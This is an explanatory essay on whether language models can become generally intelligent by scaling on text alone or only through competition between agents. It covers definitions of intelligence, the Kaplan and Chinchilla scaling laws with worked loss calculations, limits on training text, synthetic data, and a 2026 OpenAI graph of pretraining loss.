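# Can neural networks reach general intelligence by scaling on text alone, or is competition between agents needed?

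## What the two claims say

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with mental abilities as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or recognises faces. The systems that come closest today grew out of large language models, which learn by predicting text. Researchers disagree about how far that way of learning can go. The sufficiency claim is that models trained to predict text will in time become generally intelligent if they are made larger and given more to read. The necessity claim is that text leaves out something essential, and that an agent (any system that pursues a goal) becomes generally intelligent only if it must compete with other agents for resources. On this view, competition is necessary because it forces an agent to work out what its rivals know, want and will do.

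### How a language model learns

A neural network is a program built from many small units, each of which takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights and passes on a result. The weights are most of the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training rather than set by hand. Most current language models use an arrangement of units called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Its characteristic component, attention, lets the network use earlier words in a text, near or far, when it predicts the next one.

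Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. As an example of scale, they cite Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model is given the words "So long and thanks for" and predicts the next token, with a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. After each batch of predictions,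 the training procedure shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

Researchers usually report the average loss over many tokens. If the model then assigns a probability of 0.77 to "the", and "the" comes next, its loss on that token is 0.26 and its average over the two tokens is 0.54. The exponential of the average is the perplexity, here about 1.7. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 1.7 equally likely tokens.

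Pre-training repeats this exercise over an enormous body of text, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that describe how the loss falls as model size, data and computing power increase.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of a next token to copy. The model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good learner notices after some rounds and changes its guess. For language models, the reward often comes from a problem with a checkable answer, such as how many slices there are in two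 large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8. A checker rewards only the answer 48. This kind of reward is feedback on the task and involves no opponent.

In self-play, a model plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, improved this way. The rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody has to judge the games.

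### What "scaling alone" can mean

People who argue over whether scaling alone will produce AGI often mean different things by "scaling alone". In the narrowest sense, the model remains a transformer that predicts the next token of text, and engineers only add parameters, text and computing power. In a looser sense, they keep the transformer but can also change what it learns from, for instance by adding images or rewards for solved problems. They could also keep text prediction but replace the transformer with another network, such as the LSTM, an older design that passes a running memory from token to token.

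The sufficiency claim uses the narrowest meaning, which determines what counts as evidence. If a transformer became generally intelligent after long practice on rewarded mathematics problems, that would show that transformers can be generally intelligent, but it would not support the sufficiency claim. A proof that transformers cannot carry out some essential computation would refute the claim, but it would leave open whether another network could reach general intelligence by predicting text.

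Some of the best-known advocates of scaling make a weaker claim. The independent writer Gwern published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI had released GPT-3, then the largest language model. His hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning algorithms "applied to diverse experiences" at a scale that was out of reach at the time. Those experiences need not be text, which he calls an impoverished source. He says GPT is a big part of AGI but "not the whole picture". Most of his position could therefore be right even if the sufficiency claim is false.

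The claim that larger models trained on more text *will* become generally intelligent itself has two parts: that a good enough predictor of text would be generally intelligent, and that training on text can produce a predictor that good. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, thought it fairly clear in *Will scaling work?* (2023) that a model with the lowest achievable loss could automate most cognitive labour. He was much less sure that anyone could reach that loss. The essay is partly a debate between two invented characters, and the sceptic puts the shortage of good text at a factor of 100,000. Patel himself gave a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 through scaling together with better algorithms and hardware, but he thought the prospects poor if self-play and machine-made training data failed to work.

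### What counts as general intelligence

Both claims also depend on what "general intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter condensed some seventy published definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their example, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if someone changed the rules, whereas IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers intervened.

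They then turned the sentence into a formula. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal. This is more than a technicality here, since the weight on environments that contain other agents settles how much skill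 with opponents is worth.

François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that an engineer can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Given unlimited examples, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest recorded one could master any video game without becoming more intelligent. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, to test for this.

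That definition is awkward for the sufficiency claim, because Chollet discounts skill gained from more training data, and more text is exactly that. The defence is that scale itself improves learning. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which its smaller predecessor mostly could not, and Gwern took this as the main lesson of the model. If larger models need fewer examples of an unfamiliar task, then part of what they gain from the text is efficiency in Chollet's sense. His 2019 conclusion that such networks generalise only to situations close to their training data came before GPT-3.

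A more familiar standard is comparison with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. It divides intelligence into ten domains, based on the leading psychological model of human abilities, and gives each 10% of the score. On its tests, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Adding up the domains may be the wrong way to measure general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same psychology but stresses that in people an extreme deficiency in one domain usually impairs the whole. By that standard, GPT-5's total of 57% overstates its general intelligence because one of its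 domain scores is zero.

Vision and hearing are two of the scheme's ten domains, so a model that takes in and produces only text could not score above 80%, and the sufficiency claim would be false without any experiment. Its defenders must either limit general intelligence to what can be done through text or allow images and sounds to be encoded as text. Competition is supposed to force agents to develop theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else believes and wants. Hendrycks and colleagues list this as one of five abilities under a single domain, on-the-spot reasoning. Advocates of the necessity claim must therefore hold either that competition produces much more than theory of mind or that theory of mind supports many of the other abilities.

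The definitions can rate the same system very differently. OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five by self-play to play the team video game Dota 2. Chollet reports that it had 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but that ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Suppose engineers repeated the exercise for a thousand different games and packaged the results as one system. Its score under Legg and Hutter's formula would rise with every game, since the formula counts reward but not practice. Its score under Chollet's definition would barely change, because each new skill would require another 45,000 years of play. The system would also fail on most of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, since it could not read or do arithmetic.

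Something similar happens with real language models. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. He checked it against several families of definition, and it held only under a definition based on task performance, not under those of Chollet or of Hendrycks and colleagues. He did all the scoring himself, and his evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC's second edition. That edition was a response to systems that had beaten the first by using more computing power, and he notes that scores on the two are not directly comparable. Newer systems may meet Chollet's definition, but saying that a system "is AGI" still means little until we know which definition the speaker is using.

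### How the two claims bear on each other

The sufficiency claim is that a transformer trained only to predict the next token of text will become generally intelligent, given enough size, data and computing power. The necessity claim is that no system will become generally intelligent unless its training includes competition with other agents, in which success depends on predicting what they will do.

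The words "its training" limit the necessity claim to competition during the model's own training. A language model might also benefit second-hand from competition between people, because the people who wrote its text are the product of a long history of rivalry. If that inherited competition counted, a model trained only on text could satisfy the necessity claim, and the two sides would no longer disagree.

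The necessity claim is often confused with the weaker claim that competition helps. Competition might make learning more efficient, or improve bargaining and bluffing more than other training does. This is compatible with the sufficiency claim, because competition could help even if scaling on text alone is enough. An experiment in which competing agents outperform solitary ones supports the weaker claim. To support the necessity claim, it would also have to show that the solitary agents could not have caught up by other means.

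The two main claims cannot both be true, because if text prediction alone is enough for general intelligence, competition between agents is not necessary. Both can be false, though, because a system may need something that neither text nor competition provides.

| What turns out to produce general intelligence | Sufficiency claim | Necessity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction alone, in a large enough transformer | True | False |
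| Text prediction plus task feedback, where text alone falls short | False | False |
| Only training that includes competition | False | True |

In the middle row, text alone is not enough, but competition is not needed either. This possibility is easy to miss when the debate is treated as a contest between two camps, but disproving one camp's claim does not prove the other's. Task feedback is the obvious candidate for the missing ingredient, though it could also be lasting memory, senses, or a body.

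The claims also differ in what would refute them. One generally intelligent system trained without competition would refute the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim can't be refuted by a single failure, because its defenders can always answer that the model was too small. A trend can count against it, however, such as a loss that stops falling, or a loss that keeps falling while some ability does not improve.

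The best systems of 2026 cannot settle this question, because an outsider cannot tell how much of a finished model's ability came from text, from task feedback or from games against itself. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages in the training of a modern language model: pre-training, practice in following instructions, adjustment to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A leading model's success at mathematics may owe a great deal to the last stage, so it does not show what text prediction achieves by itself. It also does not show that competition is unnecessary, because the company may have used self-play without disclosing it. Jurafsky and Martin note that the details of how companies train their closed models are not public, and when Patel asked researchers at the large laboratories in 2023 why they were so confident of getting self-play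 to work, they told him they could not give specifics.

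## Whether the prediction error keeps falling as models and data grow

The sufficiency claim starts from a measured trend in which a language model's loss falls as its parameters and training text increase. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trend in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers of many sizes and tested each one on text it had not seen. The loss followed a power law in which each tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by about 16%, provided the model also had enough text and training time. Similar laws held for the amount of text and for computing power, in some cases over a more than ten-million-fold range. The network's proportions, such as its depth and width, made comparatively little difference, but the choice of a transformer did matter. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers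 but did worse on later tokens, where text from much earlier in the passage helps with prediction.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use more computing power, and they advised using most of it to make the model larger. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, from the same year, fits this pattern, with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

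Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind rejected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the updates to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla needed about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters but less than a quarter of the training text, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

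### What ten times the text and parameters buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, because text is not fully predictable. After "She ordered a cup of", even a perfect predictor could not be sure whether "tea" or "coffee" came next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its finite training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

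Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so its size penalty is 406.4 divided by (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its data penalty is 410.7 divided by (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. The predicted loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The results of the same calculation for Gopher and two imaginary larger models are below. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly six per parameter per token.

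| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

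The larger model halves the reducible loss, meaning the part above E, from 0.247 to 0.124. The total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.81 because 1.69 of it cannot be removed. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1, and the lowest possible value is 5.4. This takes a hundred times the compute, because ten times as many parameters have to process ten times as many tokens.

Halving the remaining reducible loss takes another hundredfold increase in compute. On this formula the loss never stops falling, as the premise requires, but removing seven eighths of Chinchilla's reducible loss would take about a million times its compute. Even the table's last row needs more compute than companies could recently supply. It is almost six times the size of a run of 10^27 operations that Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI discussed in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news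 site Transformer. He estimated that the smaller run would need at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 specialised chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, when the company also needed them to serve its customers.

Extra parameters cannot make up for missing text. If a model of unlimited size were trained on only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty would vanish, but the data penalty would keep the loss at 1.85. The 700-billion-parameter model in the table reaches a lower loss, 1.81, with more training text.

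The constants are less certain than their decimals suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and refitted the formula, getting 1.82 for E, 0.35 for a and 0.37 for b. With these constants, the tenfold step lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89 and removes 56% of the reducible part. The two fits give fairly similar rates of diminishing returns but differ on how much further the loss can fall. The original constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, just below the new E, which is the lower limit on loss in the new fit.

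Extrapolation from small models has nevertheless worked at least once on a large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. GPT-4's actual loss was almost exactly on the fitted curve. OpenAI measured the loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

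### How much text there is

The table's last row calls for 140 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022, revised in 2024) estimates the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that it lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. A third tenfold step, to 1,400 trillion, would exceed the upper figure. The estimate excludes poor-quality pages and private messages, and allows for training on good pages several times. If training sets kept growing as they had, the largest would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could replace books and edited articles, which enlarged the usable stock.

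The predicted period had begun by 2026. Alibaba, which publishes the size of its training sets, trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, some of them generated by other models. That is more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 a year earlier, and about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If the largest training sets doubled every year after that, they would roughly reach the estimate in 2028. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish how much text they use to train their leading models, so they may be closer to the limit.

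At that limit of 300 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's original constants give a data penalty of 0.036, so an enormous model could approach a loss of 1.73, removing about 85% of the reducible loss that Chinchilla left. The shortage of text would therefore not stop the loss from falling soon, although it would eventually keep the loss slightly above E. The sufficiency claim depends heavily on whether abilities essential to general intelligence require those last few hundredths, which cannot be determined from a scaling law for the loss.

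### Getting more out of the text

The simplest way to get more from a limited supply of text is to train on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how quickly repetition loses its value. Up to four passes worked nearly as well as the same quantity of fresh text, but the benefit faded after that. In their fitted formula, four passes over a text are worth 3.7 times its length in fresh text, sixteen are worth 10.6 times, and the limit is about 16 times, however many passes are made. Repetition is still training on text alone, and it requires nothing new except computing power. But Villalobos and colleagues had already counted several passes in their 300 trillion tokens, so adding the whole gain to that figure would count part of it twice.

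Muennighoff and colleagues also found that Python code could make up as much as half of a training set without harming the model's performance on ordinary language. Code is text too, so even the strictest defender of scaling on text alone can use it to enlarge the training set.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) considered a future in which computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. They fixed the supply of text at 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited computing. Enlarging the model and repeating the text eventually raised the loss, because the model began to memorise its training data. They prevented this by strengthening weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, and found that the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their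 predictions. They estimated that these methods together could match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less text. A single model an eighth of the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

These results count as text alone because the transformers were trained only on text, though the gain came from a better training method rather than more text. The experiment was also very small, using one seven-thousandth of the text that Chinchilla was trained on. If the fivefold saving held at full scale, it would equal about seven tenths of a tenfold step in the table's data column. That would be useful, but at the rate training sets have grown, it would postpone the shortage by only a few years.

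Models can also generate training text for other models, although this may degrade the models trained on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. Each model produced unusual material slightly less often than it appeared in its training data, so the next model had fewer examples to learn from, and the errors built up. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

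The experiment depended on throwing away most or all of the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead added each generation's text to the earlier material. The loss then stayed stable, and they proved for a simple mathematical model that the error remains bounded however many generations follow. A company that keeps its human text can therefore avoid the worst outcome. This doesn't show that machine-written text helps, but there is some evidence that it can. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, had a language model rewrite messy web pages in clearer styles, such as an encyclopedia entry or questions and answers. Training on the rewritten and original pages together reached a given quality about three times faster than training on the originals alone.

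Whether synthetic text counts as "more text alone" depends on how people make it. Rewriting a web page adds no facts, but it can make the existing ones easier to learn, and training on the result is still text prediction. One could object that the model doing the rewriting had itself been taught to follow instructions. Training moves further from text alone when a company has a model write thousands of solutions to mathematics problems and keeps only those that pass a check. The check adds information that no existing text contained, so the model is learning from task feedback even though engineers call the stage pre-training.

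Images, sound and video are the remaining sources of training data. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that they might triple the available data, which is about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Relying on them would concede that text alone is not enough, but this is not a problem for advocates of scaling such as Gwern, who never relied on text alone.

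### OpenAI's loss graph

Companies had published little about the losses of their best models since 2023, so outsiders could not check whether the trend continued. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a graph of these losses for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It shows the log-perplexity, another name for loss, of each base model from GPT-3.5 onwards. As in the GPT-4 forecast, the test text is internal OpenAI code that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki wanted to persuade AI companies to track log-perplexity together and agree on limits to development based on it.

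GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which began to solve open problems in mathematics, had about 0.76. Reversing the logarithm converts these losses into typical probabilities for the correct token of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The losses can't be meaningfully compared with Chinchilla's much higher 1.94, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose and the two companies split text into tokens differently.

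The loss did not fall at a steady rate. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes one model shown on the graph, which OpenAI describes only as internal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also sees a "remarkable acceleration" in the graph (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

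METR's first line, which falls by 0.022 a year, makes the earlier years look steadier than they were. At that rate, the loss would have fallen by just under 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and the start of 2026, but it fell that much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

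The graph suggests that the loss stayed flat because OpenAI was not scaling up its base models for most of those years, although many people thought at the time that scaling had failed. Epoch AI (2025) argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that the company put its effort into training a smaller model further after pre-training, where reinforcement learning was improving models with less compute. Headlines in late 2024 announced the end of scaling, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed most of its users. But GPT-4.5 was the one much larger model that OpenAI built in those years, and it had a lower loss than the models around it, as the scaling laws predict. By thezvi's reading, it scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which appeared more than a year later.

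### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The graph's horizontal axis shows dates, whereas a scaling law relates the loss to parameters, tokens or compute. The loss could therefore fall faster over time despite diminishing returns, if OpenAI suddenly used much more compute or learned to use it better. Raschka (2026) takes the graph in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as confirmation of what he had long argued, but would like to see it redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the improvement came from scale.

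Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI systems doing the research. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and he thinks a rush of further discoveries is conceivable as soon as 2027. He doesn't say how much of the fall came from better algorithms rather than more or better data.

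In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum contributor gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation that METR should have considered. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements together and then used computing power that was already available. The sharp bend in the graph would then reflect delayed improvements rather than a new rate of progress. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but it fits the dates and most of what Pachocki wrote.

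*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance. They imply that it halves every six to eight months, so two years of stored-up research would make the same computing power go roughly 8 to 16 times as far. If returns on OpenAI's code diminish as they do in Hoffmann's formula, the increase in effective computing power needed to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that code, which is the counterpart of E. If that floor is 0.3, the fall removed a quarter of the reducible loss, which would take a sevenfold increase, and two years of research would be enough. If the floor is 0.6, the fall removed about half of the reducible loss, which would take around an eightyfold increase, and OpenAI would also have needed much larger training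 runs. The actual floor is unknown, so research alone may or may not explain the fall.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one publicly documented method of building a model and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on many combinations of the two. With the newest text, they needed one-twelfth of the computing power to reach the same performance as with the oldest. Improvements in the models reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7.

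This makes it likely that better data also played a large part at OpenAI, but the experiment can't establish it. Patel and Han's largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and improvements in design may matter more in large models than in small ones. They also scored their models on fairly easy multiple-choice tests instead of the loss, because a fixed test text would have favoured whichever collection resembled it most. The benefit they measured came from better text, obtained through wider searches of the web and more careful filtering. This result favours the sufficiency claim, since better-chosen text is still text. But the original premise, that *more* parameters and *more* text keep lowering the loss, leaves out better text, which is one of the main reasons the loss has been falling.

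### How far the measure can be trusted

Since the test text is code, the graph might exaggerate the general improvement. A model with more code in its training mix will probably predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. Raschka lists the proportion of code among the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains. Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. He chose code because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its current models.

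OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. An uncorrected change would then hide some progress in the flat years, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of held-out text.

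A result from Microsoft gives the measure some independent support. Its model MAI-2 Base, tested with OpenAI's permission on the same code and with the same tokenizer, had a loss of 0.819. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, placed this near the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so such low losses are not unique to OpenAI's models. However, one model from one other company cannot confirm the sudden change of pace. Because different tokenizers split text differently, Suleyman proposed using loss per byte of text to compare models from companies that don't share a tokenizer.

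Pachocki lists four weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and not knowing how low the loss can go. As models approach that floor, he expects the loss to fall more slowly but each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence, so ability need not improve more slowly. His evidence is that striking new abilities appeared at successively lower losses. But thezvi replies that almost everything about these models was improving over the same period, so the lower loss may not have caused the leap in mathematics. Pachocki also concedes that predicting code is not a task anyone cares about in itself. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could put together a shared test fairly easily, and that the unknown floor and the choice of task are problems only for deciding when to impose a limit.

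They worry more about manipulation. A company could train a highly capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would then assign a probability of zero to the first Z in the test text, which would make its loss infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company might do something less obvious with its tokenizer or train for an objective other than predicting the next token. Such tricks make a model look worse than it is, which a company would want if regulators limited how low the loss could go. The tricks are no reason to suspect the numbers OpenAI published, which make its models look good.

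The remaining weakness on Pachocki's list is that the loss doesn't reflect anything a company does after pre-training, and this weakness bears most on the sufficiency claim. A model can solve much harder problems when it reasons in writing before answering, but its prediction loss stays the same. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models improved enormously while the loss of their base models, except GPT-4.5, hardly changed. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that other kinds of training could already turn today's base models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, even if the loss never falls again.

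## Whether predicting text well requires general intelligence

A falling loss supports the sufficiency claim only if the model also becomes more intelligent. Advocates argue that people use knowledge and reasoning when they write, so a model must reproduce both to predict their writing closely enough. They also assume that training produces this general ability instead of a collection of shortcuts, and that a suitable prompt can get the model to use it.

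### Why prediction might require reasoning

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern tracks a model's loss during training, measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. The loss falls to about 5 bits when the model learns how common each letter is, and to 3 or 4 when it learns to spell. At about 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they pass for human writing, though only for a few lines. The model's spelling and grammar are fine at this stage, but it still writes that ice cream melts in the freezer, or calls a character alive and, ten sentences later, dead. People guessing the next character reach about 0.7 bits.

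Such errors are rare, so they hardly affect the average loss. Suppose that once in 10,000 characters a model gives the right word a probability of 0.1, where an attentive reader would give it 0.9. Correcting this would save about 3.2 bits each time, or 0.0003 bits per character. Gwern concludes that the small reductions in loss late in training require the most thought. If he is right, the small reductions that Hoffmann's formula predicts from further scaling could still bring large gains in intelligence.

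Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in 2023. On the last page of a detective novel, the detective announces who the murderer is, and the model has to predict the name. If there are eight suspects and the model gives each the same probability, its loss on that word is 2.08. If it uses the clues to give the culprit a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.11. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, quote his general point that good prediction requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". But a model could also predict the name without working through the clues, if its training data included a review that gives away the ending or if it had learned that crime writers tend to choose the least likely suspect.

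Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, argued the same year that predicting an author can be harder than being one. Some web pages list phrases next to their hashes, which are codes that a computer can calculate instantly from a phrase but that nobody knows how to reverse. Whoever wrote the page only had to calculate the hash, but a model that sees the hash first has to reverse it to predict the phrase. Similarly, a chemist who writes up an experiment copies the result from an instrument, whereas a model would have to work it out from chemistry. The training task therefore stays hard even for a model as clever as the people who wrote the text.

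### From a perfect predictor to a trained one

The argument is weakest when it moves from a perfect predictor to the models people can train. In Yudkowsky's example, a perfect predictor of the web could reverse hashes, but nobody expects the next language model to do so. Its loss can fall smoothly anyway, because it improves at other things. Similarly, general intelligence might be necessary for perfect prediction but beyond any model that anyone can train.

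Gwern saw this gap himself. He calls the argument logically impeccable but says it never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. Computer scientists know several algorithms that can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Text prediction might also work only in theory. It might require more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

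The last possibility is serious because learning trivia also lowers the loss. If a model memorises more names and stock phrases and so gives every word a 1% higher probability, its loss falls by about 0.014 bits per word. At six characters per word, that is 0.0024 bits per character, more than seven times the reduction from no longer contradicting itself in the example above. Even if the last reductions in loss depend partly on reasoning, they also depend on a great deal of trivia, so the size of a reduction doesn't show which of the two the model has learned.

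Gwern argues that memorising eventually takes up too much space. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so at first it does better by memorising. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and 8.1 billion for five-digit numbers. With enough variety in the text, the general method becomes the most compact way to predict the answers. Other kinds of reasoning could plausibly work like this, but only experiments can show whether they do.

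### What GPT-3 learned from text

In 2020, GPT-3 provided the first strong evidence that neural networks might reach general intelligence by scaling on text alone. It was a base model, 117 times as large as GPT-2, and its most surprising ability was in-context learning. If a prompt contained a few English words and their French translations, followed by one more English word, GPT-3 would continue with the French for it. Its parameters did not change, so whatever it learned from the examples lasted only as long as the prompt. The same method worked for arithmetic, anagrams and analogy questions from an American college entrance test, although OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 for any of these tasks.

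Text prediction can produce this ability because documents are full of repeating patterns, such as lists, glossaries and worked exercises. A model that picks up the pattern early predicts the rest of the page better. GPT-3 had no other stage of training, so its breadth must have come from the text.

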